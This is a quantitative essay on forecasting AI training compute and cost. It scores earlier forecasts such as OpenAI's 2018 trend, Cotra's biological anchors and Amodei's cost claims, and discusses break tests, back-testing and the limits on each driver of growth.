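| April to June | $50 to $150 | 1.3 months | $5,400 |
| June to July | $150 to $162 | 9 months | $820 |
| July to August | $162 to $600 | 0.5 months | $113,000 |
| April to August | $50 to $600 | 1.1 months | $7,200 |

The highest forecast is nearly 140 times the lowest. If usage doubled every month, the median researcher would use about $2.5 million worth of tokens a day by August 2027.

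OpenAI's compute budget would stop that growth much sooner. The average is higher than the median, because the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 a day. Suppose 1,000 researchers average $1,000 each, or $1 million a day in total. OpenAI's expected compute spending for 2026 comes to $137 million a day. With monthly doubling, coding agents would use up that entire amount in a little over seven months. (Serving the tokens costs OpenAI less than the customer price, but even if the cost were only a quarter of the price, this would add just two months.)

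The increase may also have been a single step. Willison guesses that it began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, usage could level off, as it did between June and July, until the next strong model arrives. A more expensive model would also raise the dollar value of the same number of tokens. But heavier use probably explains much of the rise, because OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff before June and 3.1 times as many by mid-August.

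For a forecast several months ahead, the monthly doubling is best treated as evidence that usage can rise very quickly after models or working habits change. A forecaster can then estimate how many agents each researcher will run, for how long and at what hourly cost, and check the total against the compute OpenAI can spare for the agents.

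## Checking earlier forecasts against outcomes

Some forecasts of training compute and cost are now old enough to check. A simple score is the error in factors of ten:

error = log₁₀(forecast / outcome)

A forecast's score is the base-10 logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome, so a forecast of twice the outcome scores 0.3, ten times the outcome scores 1, and half the outcome scores −0.3. A forecast can be scored only if it states a quantity and a date and outsiders can estimate the outcome. Because these estimates are often good only to a factor of three, an error smaller than about 0.5 may be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

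### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei, fitted one of the first growth curves for training compute. They plotted fifteen well-known models, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. They counted operations where they could and otherwise estimated compute from GPU time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. For AlexNet, the two methods differed by 7%. On the fitted line, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5x a year, and it rose 300,000-fold over the whole period. They aimed to estimate each model's compute to within a factor of two or three, so measurement error can't explain much of that growth.

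OpenAI set no end date for the trend, but thought it could last several more years and that it would be a mistake to confidently expect an early end. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) quotes testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in which Greg Brockman, another of the company's founders, expected the growth to continue for five years on proven hardware. His forecast therefore ran to mid-2023, three months after the release of GPT-4.

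The size of the error depends on where the extrapolation starts. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put OpenAI's fitted line at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, on the day GPT-3 came out. A forecaster could also have started from the record, AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017, which was already far above the line. Doubling every 3.4 months from each starting point gives:

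| Model | Estimated compute | Fitted line | Error | Extended from AlphaGo Zero | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.7 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.9 | 8.9 × 10^28 | 3.6 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^29 | 3.0 | 2.6 × 10^31 | 4.7 |

The figure for Grok 4, the largest known run, comes from Epoch AI. By Brockman's deadline, the forecast was too high by a factor of about 80 if it started from the fitted line and about 4,500 if it started from the record. Starting from the record adds a constant 1.7 orders of magnitude to the error, while the error from the slope grows every year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest run grew 4.2x a year. In 2022, Epoch AI used a larger sample and found that compute had doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning, or 4x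 a year.

OpenAI's history of the period suggests that compute grew so fast because developers used more GPUs per training run. Until 2014 most of its examples used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100, and after that new methods let developers spread a run over many more. Epoch AI proposes, without much confidence, that there was a compute overhang: experiments were small relative to the compute developers could already buy, so developers could scale them quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. The two game-playing systems at the end of OpenAI's series also made the trend line steeper.

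If compute grows 11.5x a year at constant prices, a $5 million cluster grows to $1 trillion in five years, so the absolute limits on spending were closer than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI had estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and the limits seemed far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

### Warnings that the trend was unaffordable

Ryan Carey did a version of this sum in July 2018, two months after OpenAI's article. Carey took compute to be growing tenfold every 0.97 years and its price to be falling tenfold every h years, with h between 4 and 12. The time until a run reaches a spending ceiling is then

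years = log₁₀(ceiling / current cost) / (1/0.97 − 1/h)

Carey took the current cost to be $10 million, an estimate for AlphaGo Zero. The spending ceiling was $200 billion for a government, or 1% of US GDP, about the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. For a company it was $20 billion, roughly a year's research budget at Amazon or Google. The formula gives 4.5 to 5.5 years for the government and 3.5 to 4.2 for the company. The published ranges are a few months longer because Carey used 0.97 in a footnote as orders of magnitude per year, when it is years per order of magnitude. Allowing for a large one-off gain from specialised chips, Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most.

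The $10 million starting cost was probably too high. It included earlier experiments, and Carey put the final run alone at about $3 million, five times the $600,000 in Epoch AI's later cost table. But at such a fast growth rate, a fivefold error in the starting cost moves the forecast date by less than a year.

Lohn and Musser found the same insensitivity in early 2022. They priced OpenAI's line at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaflop/s-day, and got:

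- more than $450 million for the largest run at the end of 2021
- $13 billion, the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson, by May 2023
- more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026

If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Chip supply set a similar limit. Lohn and Musser calculated that by December 2025 a model on the trend line would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years. If they had undercounted the chips tenfold, this would happen only a year later. They expected the trend to break within two or three years and suspected that it already had, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute on the trend line.

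Both warnings that the trend couldn't last were correct, but growth slowed years before spending reached the ceilings. GPT-4 cost about $40 million, one five-hundredth of Carey's limit for a company.

Neither warning gave a replacement growth rate, which matters more for a cost forecast. Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing, but at a slower rate, and advised policymakers to put talent ahead of computing power because future progress would depend more on efficiency. Developers then increased the compute of the largest run 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. A forecaster who took the warning to mean that compute would stay at GPT-3's level would have had an error of −3.2 orders of magnitude by July 2025, about as large as the +3.0 from extending OpenAI's trend line.

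Lohn and Musser did much better with a single hypothetical model. They defined GPT-4, then unreleased, as having a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3, and estimated that training it would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million. GPT-4 actually took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $78 million at cloud prices, so the errors were 0.3 and 0.4 orders of magnitude. Some of this accuracy was luck, because the hundredfold increase was an arbitrary definition. Still, estimating the next model's compute and cost from its likely size is a useful check on a curve whose forecasts have become inaccurate.

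### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published "Biological Anchors", a long report on when developers could afford to train AI capable of transforming the economy. Cotra estimated the compute required from biological comparisons, such as the human brain's computation. The other half of the model was a cost forecast with three inputs: FLOP per dollar, spending on the largest run and algorithmic progress.

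Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, collected these assumptions and compared them with answers from a 2022 tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Later data allow a rough score for Cotra's inputs:

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest run by 2025 | $1 billion | $500 million | 0.3 |
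| FLOP per dollar in 2025, original report | about 4 × 10^17 | about 10^18 | −0.4 |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025, 2022 update | 3.8 × 10^18 | about 10^18 | 0.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x a year | 3.0x a year | −1.8 after five years |

The later estimates of spending and FLOP per dollar are based on Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $500 million to train.

#### Hardware and spending

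Cotra revised the hardware figure in 2022 for three reasons. The original report used Nvidia's V100 as its reference chip, although the A100 was two to three times as powerful. It used public rental prices, although large companies paid two to three times less. It also assumed one-third utilisation, but actual utilisation had since risen to about half. Together, these corrections raise FLOP per dollar by a factor of 6 to 14, which puts the original assumption near 4 × 10^17.

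Each correction was reasonable, but together they overshot. In 2023, Hadshar judged that Cotra's revised figure for 2024 would be closer to the outcome than the superforecasters' 7 × 10^17. Grok 4's figure of 10^18 is closer to the superforecasters' forecast, perhaps because the cost of a complete run includes servers, networking and idle chip time.

The spending forecast looks good in 2025 but would have looked bad earlier. Cotra thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. In Epoch AI's cost table, the record was still between $4 million and $5 million in both years, so the forecasts were too high by about 0.6 and 1.2 orders of magnitude. Cotra was also counting unreleased models, and guessed that the largest of these were two to eight times the size of the published ones. Even if we multiply the record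 by eight to allow for them, the 2021 forecast is still too high. In 2022, after technology shares fell, Cotra became a little less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025, but the record then rose tenfold in a single year.

By contrast, the superforecasters' median for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the record in Epoch AI's table was $50 million, an error of only −0.2. But they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after that, so their forecast for 2025 was about $38 million, an error of −1.1. Many had applied a modest multiplier to current costs, which some believed had been stable at around $10 million. Some used hardware data so old that they forecast future prices above those already available.

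Cotra's two cost inputs also show how errors can cancel. The compute of the largest run is spending times FLOP per dollar, and the original assumptions give

$10^9 × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's forecast was almost exactly right because it assumed twice the actual spending and less than half the actual FLOP per dollar. With the revised FLOP per dollar and the same spending, the forecast becomes 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times the actual total.

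#### Algorithmic progress

The largest error was in algorithmic progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective. It relies on a review that John Crox published in 2025 of a later model by Tom Davidson, which made similar assumptions. Effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7x a year against a forecast of 3.6x. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 2.97 each year. Algorithms account for 3.0 / 1.3, or 2.31, of that, and

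log(2.31) / log(2.97) = 0.77

so about three-quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from one input. Over five years the whole error is −2.4 and the part due to algorithms is −1.8.

Cotra had based this input mainly on the AlexNet study, which covered six image-recognition models and implied a gain of 1.7x a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that a narrow benchmark is easier to optimise for than general ability. Keeping 1.7x would have reduced the five-year error from −1.8 to about −1.2, so the adjustment caused roughly a third of the error. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by then and left little to improve, whereas efficiency rises faster on frontier tasks.

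Cotra warned in the report that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of the model's four main components. But the model used a single rate for it instead of a range, and in 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model as overconfident for this reason.

The 3.0x figure is also uncertain. Using Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6x a year, the five-year error would be −3.3. The direction of Cotra's error is fairly certain, but its size depends on which later study is right.

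#### Training time

Astral Codex Ten also lists a driver that Cotra and Davidson left out, the length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that frontier language models' training time has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Growth of 1.4x a year compounds to 5.4x over five years, or 0.7 on the error scale.

A forecaster has to add training time separately if "spending" means the money invested in a cluster, because the same chips do more computation in a longer run. But Cotra's input was the dollar cost of one run, which already rises with the run's length. Multiplying the growth of that cost by another 1.4x would count training time twice.

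### Billion-dollar training runs

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected a $1 billion training run by the start of 2027. That deadline is now a few weeks away, and no public estimate has reached that cost. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the record training cost in Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

The projection has stayed close to the record so far:

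| Date | 2.4x trend from GPT-4 | Highest public estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $305 million | $500 million | −0.2 |
| July 2026 | $740 million | about $500 million | 0.2 |
| Start of 2027 | about $1 billion | about $500 million, if nothing changes | 0.3 |

All of these errors are smaller than the uncertainty about Grok 4's cost. The 90% range that Cottier and colleagues found for models trained on GPUs, 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, would put Grok 4's cost between $150 million and $2 billion, so it may already have cost more than $1 billion.

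A more expensive run may also be missing from the data, because developers have disclosed little about the largest models of 2026. Anthropic's disclosure narrows the possibilities slightly. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million to $556 million under the assumptions used earlier, so the Claude models below that limit probably cost less than $1 billion. The disclosure gives no figure for the models above it. The projection is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and no one will be able to check it in January 2027 unless a developer publishes a cost.

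Amodei's own forecasts were much steeper. In an April 2024 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, Amodei said that models then in training, due later that year or early in 2025, cost close to $1 billion. Amodei expected the cost to be $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A few months later, on a podcast run by Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Amodei spoke of models costing $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027.

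Whether these statements were right depends on which cost Amodei meant:

| Amodei's figure | As the cost of a final run | As the price of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| About $1 billion, in training in 2024 | Highest public estimate: $50 million in 2024, $500 million by mid-2025 | GPT-4's hardware had already cost about $800 million |
| $5 billion to $10 billion, 2025–2026 | Highest public estimate: about $500 million | About $10 billion for Grok 4, at GPT-4's ratio |
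| $100 billion, 2025–2027 | Twice OpenAI's expected compute bill for all of 2026 | No estimate for a single run |

The $10 billion estimate for Grok 4's hardware assumes that the hardware cost twenty times as much to buy as the training run cost, as it did for GPT-4. The true ratio is probably lower if Grok 4 trained for longer. On that reading, Amodei's forecast for 2025 was about right.

The larger figures mostly failed as forecasts of a final run's cost. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and OpenAI roughly twice that, so neither could have completed a $10 billion run that year. If final runs make up the same 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026 as in 2024, they will total $3.5 billion across all its models. A $10 billion run at another company, such as Google, is harder to rule out because there is no comparable breakdown of its spending. A $100 billion run in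 2025 or 2026 is not credible for any company whose spending is known, and it is too early to judge 2027.

The first statement, about models in training in 2024, is the hardest to judge. Amodei could see Anthropic's budget, which outsiders couldn't, but he wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the company's leading model for much of 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. All of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 together cost about $500 million. Amodei may have been including experiments, in which case Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier of 2.2 would bring even a $450 million run to about $1 billion. Or the model may never have been released. Public evidence can't show which explanation is right, so the statement can't be scored.

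### Kinds of error

The forecasts went wrong in different ways, and a forecaster can test for each before publishing:

| Kind of error | Example | Size | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up phase taken for a lasting rate | OpenAI's line, extended to GPT-4 | 1.9 | Ask which sources of past growth can continue |
| Omitted driver | Training time, in a forecast based on cluster size | −0.7 over five years | Write out the full cost identity and check that each factor appears once |
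| Wrong input data | Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress | −1.8 over five years | Rerun the model with rates from other tasks |
| Offsetting errors | Cotra's compute for the largest run in 2025 | −0.1 in total, from inputs at 0.3 and −0.4 | Score every input as well as the total |

A catch-up phase is the hardest to recognise in time because the curve fits the data well until growth slows. OpenAI's researchers had a useful clue in their own chip counts. An eight-GPU experiment can grow a hundredfold inside an existing data centre, but once a run fills the data centre, it can grow only as fast as the owner adds capacity. A forecaster can estimate how much of the available hardware the largest run uses, and stop extending the old growth rate when that share nears its limit.

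Wrong inputs are easier to find because alternatives are often published. The study behind Cotra's rate of improvement covered one task, and a second task with twice that rate would have shown how much the forecast depended on the choice of task. Inputs also need to be tested together. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one, so the combined error was bigger than testing any single input would have suggested.

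Secrecy can also make a forecast impossible to score. Forecasters can't make developers publish their costs, but they can say in advance what will count as the outcome. For example, a forecast of "the highest amortised cost in Epoch AI's table on 1 January 2027, in 2023 dollars" can be scored even if the table later turns out to be wrong. "Models will cost $10 billion" is harder to score because it could refer to the chips, the training run or the whole project, and for Grok 4 the first two differ by a factor of up to twenty.

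## Deciding whether the old trend applies to new conditions

Extending a trend assumes that whatever produced the old data will also produce the new. A forecaster can check this assumption in four ways: test the data for a structural break (a date at which growth changes), back-test the method on past years, ask whether each source of growth can continue, and look for changes in how developers train models. The results can conflict because each check misses things another can find.

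### Testing for a structural break

A break test fits one straight line to the logarithm of the data, then two lines that meet at a break date, and compares them. Two lines nearly always fit better, because the forecaster can choose an extra slope and the date of the break. The comparison therefore needs a penalty for extra parameters. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

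RSS is the sum of squared distances from the fitted line, n is the number of data points, and k is the number of parameters, which is two for one line and four for two lines. If one model's BIC is lower by d, the data support that model over the other by roughly e^(d/2) to one.

Epoch AI applied this test in its 2024 review of training compute. It chose the break date with the lowest BIC, and left out dates with fewer than ten models on either side. It also ran a cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the lines to nine-tenths of the models and measures the squared error on the rest:

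| Models included | BIC of two lines minus BIC of one | Error, one line | Error, two lines | Break | Growth after break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten at release | −37.9 | 0.74 | 0.63 | January 2018 | 3.3x |
| Top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | −20.9 | 0.53 | 0.51 | January 2018 | 4.2x |
| Top-ten language models | −14.9 | 0.51 | 0.42 | June 2020 | 5.0x |
| All notable models | +6.2 | 3.27 | 3.27 | December 2018 | 5.6x |

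For frontier models, Epoch AI prefers a fit in which growth slows to 4.2x a year after about 2018. The BIC difference of 20.9 corresponds to odds of about 35,000 to one in favour of the break, but adding the break hardly reduced the error on held-out models. The estimated date of the break ranges from October 2016 to August 2019, which Epoch AI calls an 80% interval in its text and a 90% interval in its appendix. Allowing the trend to jump at the break as well as change slope raises the estimate of later growth to 4.8x a year. The test therefore gives strong evidence that growth slowed, but weak evidence about when and by how much.

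For all notable models, BIC favoured a single line over one with a break. An ordinary significance test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.01 for a break, but that test assumes the break date was fixed in advance, and searching for the best date makes false positives more likely. BIC can also mislead, as it may have for Google DeepMind's largest models, where it favoured a break. Adding the break raised the cross-validation error, so Epoch AI kept the single line.

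Tests for a break in a trend are worst at detecting recent changes. Suppose growth in training compute falls from 5x to 3x a year. After one year, new models use three-fifths of the compute the old trend predicts, but compute estimates are often wrong by a factor of three. The gap takes more than two years to get that large, though averaging over several models reveals it sooner. If the forecaster allows a very late break, the estimated growth rate after it can be meaningless. In some of Epoch AI's resampled data for notable models, the break fell in October 2023, and the upper end of the interval for recent growth was 107,494x a year.

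Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Epoch's trend of 5x a year for frontier language models implies a record of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4's total. Growth may have slowed, developers may have kept larger runs secret, or the wait for a new record may be ordinary. A break test can't distinguish these explanations without data on the missing models.

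### Back-testing the forecast

In a back-test, the forecaster picks a past date, fits the trend using only earlier data, and scores the forecast against what happened next. This is a harder test than Epoch AI's cross-validation, which mostly fills gaps between known models.

Starting from GPT-3 and extending the growth rates that Epoch AI found in data from before June 2020 gives these errors in factors of ten:

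| Growth rate from older data | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x (notable models) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 6.9x (frontier models) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The frontier sample did worse because its slope came mostly from the fast growth before 2018, even though it looks more relevant to a forecast of the largest runs. Its error also grows with the horizon, which is the usual sign of a wrong slope.

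Grok 4, released in 2025, provides a test of Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. A forecaster could have started from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP and applied either the 4.2x annual growth rate after the break or the 5.3x rate of the single line. Those rates give 4.9 × 10^26 and 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26. The slower rate came closer, but the estimate for Grok 4 is too rough to show which rate is better. The two forecasts would take almost five years to differ by a factor of three, so a short back-test can't distinguish between them, and the choice makes little difference to a one-year forecast.

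A back-test can identify methods that would have failed in the past, but not limits that growth has yet to reach. It can also make a method look more accurate than it would have been, because today's database contains corrections that a forecaster in 2020 didn't have. Repeating the test from several starting dates, as Farmer and Lafond did, makes the result depend less on luck, although forecasts that cover the same years aren't independent.

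### Asking whether each driver can continue

Training compute is a product:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × run length

Training compute for frontier language models grew 4.8x per year in Epoch AI's data. Longer training runs contributed a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of about 3.4 for more and better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 AI computing clusters, attributes most of the growth to larger clusters, which now contain more than 100,000 chips.

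#### Longer runs

A long training run ties the developer to ageing chips and methods. Suppose the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and technology improves by a factor r each year. Starting L years before the deadline gives

effective compute ∝ L × r^(−L)

The first factor increases with the length of the run, and the second decreases the earlier the run starts. Their product is largest when L = 1 / ln(r). Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, so r is 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months. With Ho and colleagues' figure of 6x for algorithms, the best length falls to 5.7 months.

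A training run can somewhat exceed the best length without losing much effective compute. At Epoch AI's rates, a one-year run achieves only 6% less effective compute than a run of the best length, although it uses 40% more chip time, and an 18-month run achieves 30% less. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the limit is one year instead, Epoch AI's central estimate for reaching it is March 2029.

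If training runs stop getting longer, Epoch AI's data imply that compute growth will slow from 4.8x to about 3.2x a year. Cost growth would also slow, from 3.5x to about 2.5x a year, because developers would no longer be paying for more chip time through longer runs. They could offset the slowdown in compute by building clusters faster or by training across several data centres, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They may also be able to add new chips mid-run, which would weaken the case for keeping runs short.

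#### More chips

Chip supply is growing more slowly than frontier training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. It grew roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI's dashboard.

Total installed capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, as Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That is faster than the recent 2.5x annual growth in sales because it includes the surge of 2023. Installed capacity is the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing 2.5x a year, capacity growth will slow towards 2.5x.

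The 2.5x figure is also consistent with buyers' spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar buys about 1.49x as much computing as the year before. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5.

#### A larger share of the world's chips

A training run can grow faster than world capacity only by taking a larger share of it. Suppose a run uses 2% of capacity and grows 5x a year while capacity grows 2.5x. The share doubles each year and reaches 100% after

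years = log(1 / 0.02) / log(5 / 2.5) = 5.6

The 2% is realistic. At 40% utilisation, a 100-day run the size of Grok 4 needs about 145,000 H100 chips. World capacity in mid-2025 was probably around 9 million H100 equivalents, so the share is about 1.6%. The date of the limit depends heavily on the other assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Years until the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| World capacity grows 3.3x a year | 9.4 |
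| No run can use more than 20% of capacity | 3.3 |
| The run also lengthens from four months to nine | 6.8 |

The 20% ceiling is more realistic than 100% because developers compete for chips and also need them to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, for all purposes. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

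That leaves room for a few years of rapid growth. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and kept growing 4x a year while the total grew 3x, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, 4x growth would require worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Otherwise, it expects frontier compute to keep growing, but more slowly, since even constant spending adds chips every year.

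Developers can also enlarge a training run by taking compute from their other work. Final runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so in principle it could move a lot more compute to them. But serving customers uses the same chips, and in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10x a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4x.

Looking at what drives a trend can reveal a limit years before any slowdown appears in the data. It can't predict exactly when growth will slow, because developers respond to a shortage of one input by using more of another, and some future growth may come from sources nobody has listed yet.

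### Looking for a change of method

A trend can also become a poor guide when developers change their methods. When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, pretraining used 90 to 99% of training compute, according to an article Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind policy staff. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train its first reasoning model, o1-preview, which it released in September 2024.

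The gains were large for the compute involved. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1 at its high reasoning setting scored 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and added less than 10% to its training compute. Part of the gain came from using more compute at inference, not from reinforcement learning alone.

Compute for this kind of training then grew about tenfold every three to five months. That rate could not last. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 10% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pretraining grows 5x a year. Reinforcement learning would match pretraining after about five months and then make up most of the total, and the supply of chips would soon limit its growth. A forecaster who extended the early rate would repeat the mistake in OpenAI's 2018 extrapolation, which treated a catch-up phase as permanent.

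The change affects compute and cost differently. Take a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $139 million at 40% utilisation, and add the same number of FLOP of reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation:

| | Pretraining only | With equal reinforcement learning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2x |
| Cost | $139 million | $695 million | 5x |

A break test on compute would probably not detect a doubling, given the errors in the estimates. The fivefold rise in cost is easier to detect, but only if researchers estimate utilisation separately for each stage. A forecaster who assumed the old cost per FLOP would miss most of the increase.

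Some new methods don't appear in the compute data. Epoch AI's totals leave out the compute used to generate artificial training data, which for Microsoft's Phi-4 was equivalent to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. If developers move more work into such methods, growth in training compute can appear to slow while spending continues to rise. Forecasters can't use pretraining loss to detect this shift either, because, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

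#### The acceleration in capabilities

The change does show up in benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses Ho and colleagues' method to put models on one scale. Epoch AI tested for a break in the trend across the 17 models that set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the record rises 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

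With 17 points, two lines must reduce the sum of squared errors by at least 28% to overcome the BIC penalty. They reduced it by about 41%, which favours the break by roughly six to one. In about a fifth of the resampled data sets, a single line had the better BIC. The evidence for this break is much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown in compute. Epoch AI also didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

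The 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the release of o1-preview in September. This doesn't quite fit the obvious explanation that reasoning models caused the break. The mismatch may arise because the fit requires the two lines to meet. If reasoning models made the record jump in September, a fit with this constraint would place the break earlier. The record did rise four points on the day o1-preview was released, although some of this was ordinary progress since the previous record in May.

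Later data support a faster rate. The record was 154 in November 2025. Another year of growth would bring it to 162 at the old rate, or to 169 or 170 at the new rate. Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026.

A single high score is still weak evidence of a further acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for an earlier jump by Anthropic. The company may have been catching up on an index where it had lagged. It may have made a large, one-off increase in training compute, which would only bring later progress forward. Its models may have been learning general skills that make further progress faster, or AI may have made the company's researchers much more productive. Only the last two explanations would justify a higher growth rate in a forecast.

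### Do trends outlast their drivers?

Forecasters disagree about how much weight to give a limit that has not yet appeared in the data. Some trust the aggregate trend because it has continued despite many reasons to expect a break. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the compute of notable models had grown 4.4x a year. Two years later, with more than three times as many models, it found 4.1x. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, offered some reasons for this regularity in *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an interview with Filan. Companies are encouraged to grow steadily rather than in sudden jumps because they learn from each increase in scale before they risk more money on the next, and because waiting lets them use better methods and chips.

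Calculated limits also tend to change. In the same 2024 interview, Sevilla estimated that a year's production of H100 chips could supply about 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at full speed. By the end of 2025, the world's operational chips could have supplied about 14 times as much. A forecaster who had treated the 2024 figure as a fixed limit would have predicted too early an end to growth.

Other forecasters argue that a trend lasts only as long as its causes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Task length and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, so growth in task length must be proportional to growth in compute. If compute growth slowed, progress would slow too, even though earlier data on task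 length showed no slowdown.

Anthropic disclosed that it used less than 10^26 FLOP, under a fifth of Grok 4's total, to train some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026. Capabilities therefore improved without record-sized training runs. This is consistent with the argument above because Anthropic's total spending on compute was still growing about 4x a year, and much of it paid for research.

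The disagreement is mainly about whether developers can substitute one driver of growth for another. If they can, an aggregate trend can continue after one driver is lost, for example because developers train for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. Both substitutes have limits that forecasters can't see in the old data. Past trends are therefore good evidence for the next year or two, but the limits on drivers deserve more weight in a forecast for 2030 or later.

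### Weighing old data when the checks disagree

If a break test finds nothing but a driver will reach its limit within the forecast period, the forecaster should plan for the limit. The test can't detect a change that hasn't happened. One solution is to use the old growth rate until the limit and a slower one afterwards. Take a $500 million run that uses 2% of world capacity, and suppose that no run can exceed 20%. If performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, the cost of the largest run would be:

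| Growth in training compute | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year throughout | $5.6 billion | $213 billion |
| 5x until the run uses 20% of capacity, then 2.5x | $5.6 billion | $66 billion |
| 2.5x a year throughout | $1.4 billion | $6.6 billion |

The limit makes no difference to the two-year forecast but cuts the five-year one by more than two-thirds. The last row is a reasonable low scenario if the run's share of capacity has already stopped growing. A forecaster who can't rule out any of these paths should publish each one with a probability, because averaging the growth rates would hide how much they differ.

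If a break test favours recent data but a back-test can't confirm it, reducing the weight of older data is usually better than dropping it all. The forecaster can give each model a weight of 2^(−age / h), where h is the age at which the weight falls to half that of a new model. With h set to three years, a nine-year-old model gets an eighth of the weight of a new one. Back-tests from several dates can help choose h. If the forecast changes a lot when h goes from two years to four, the forecast range should include both results.

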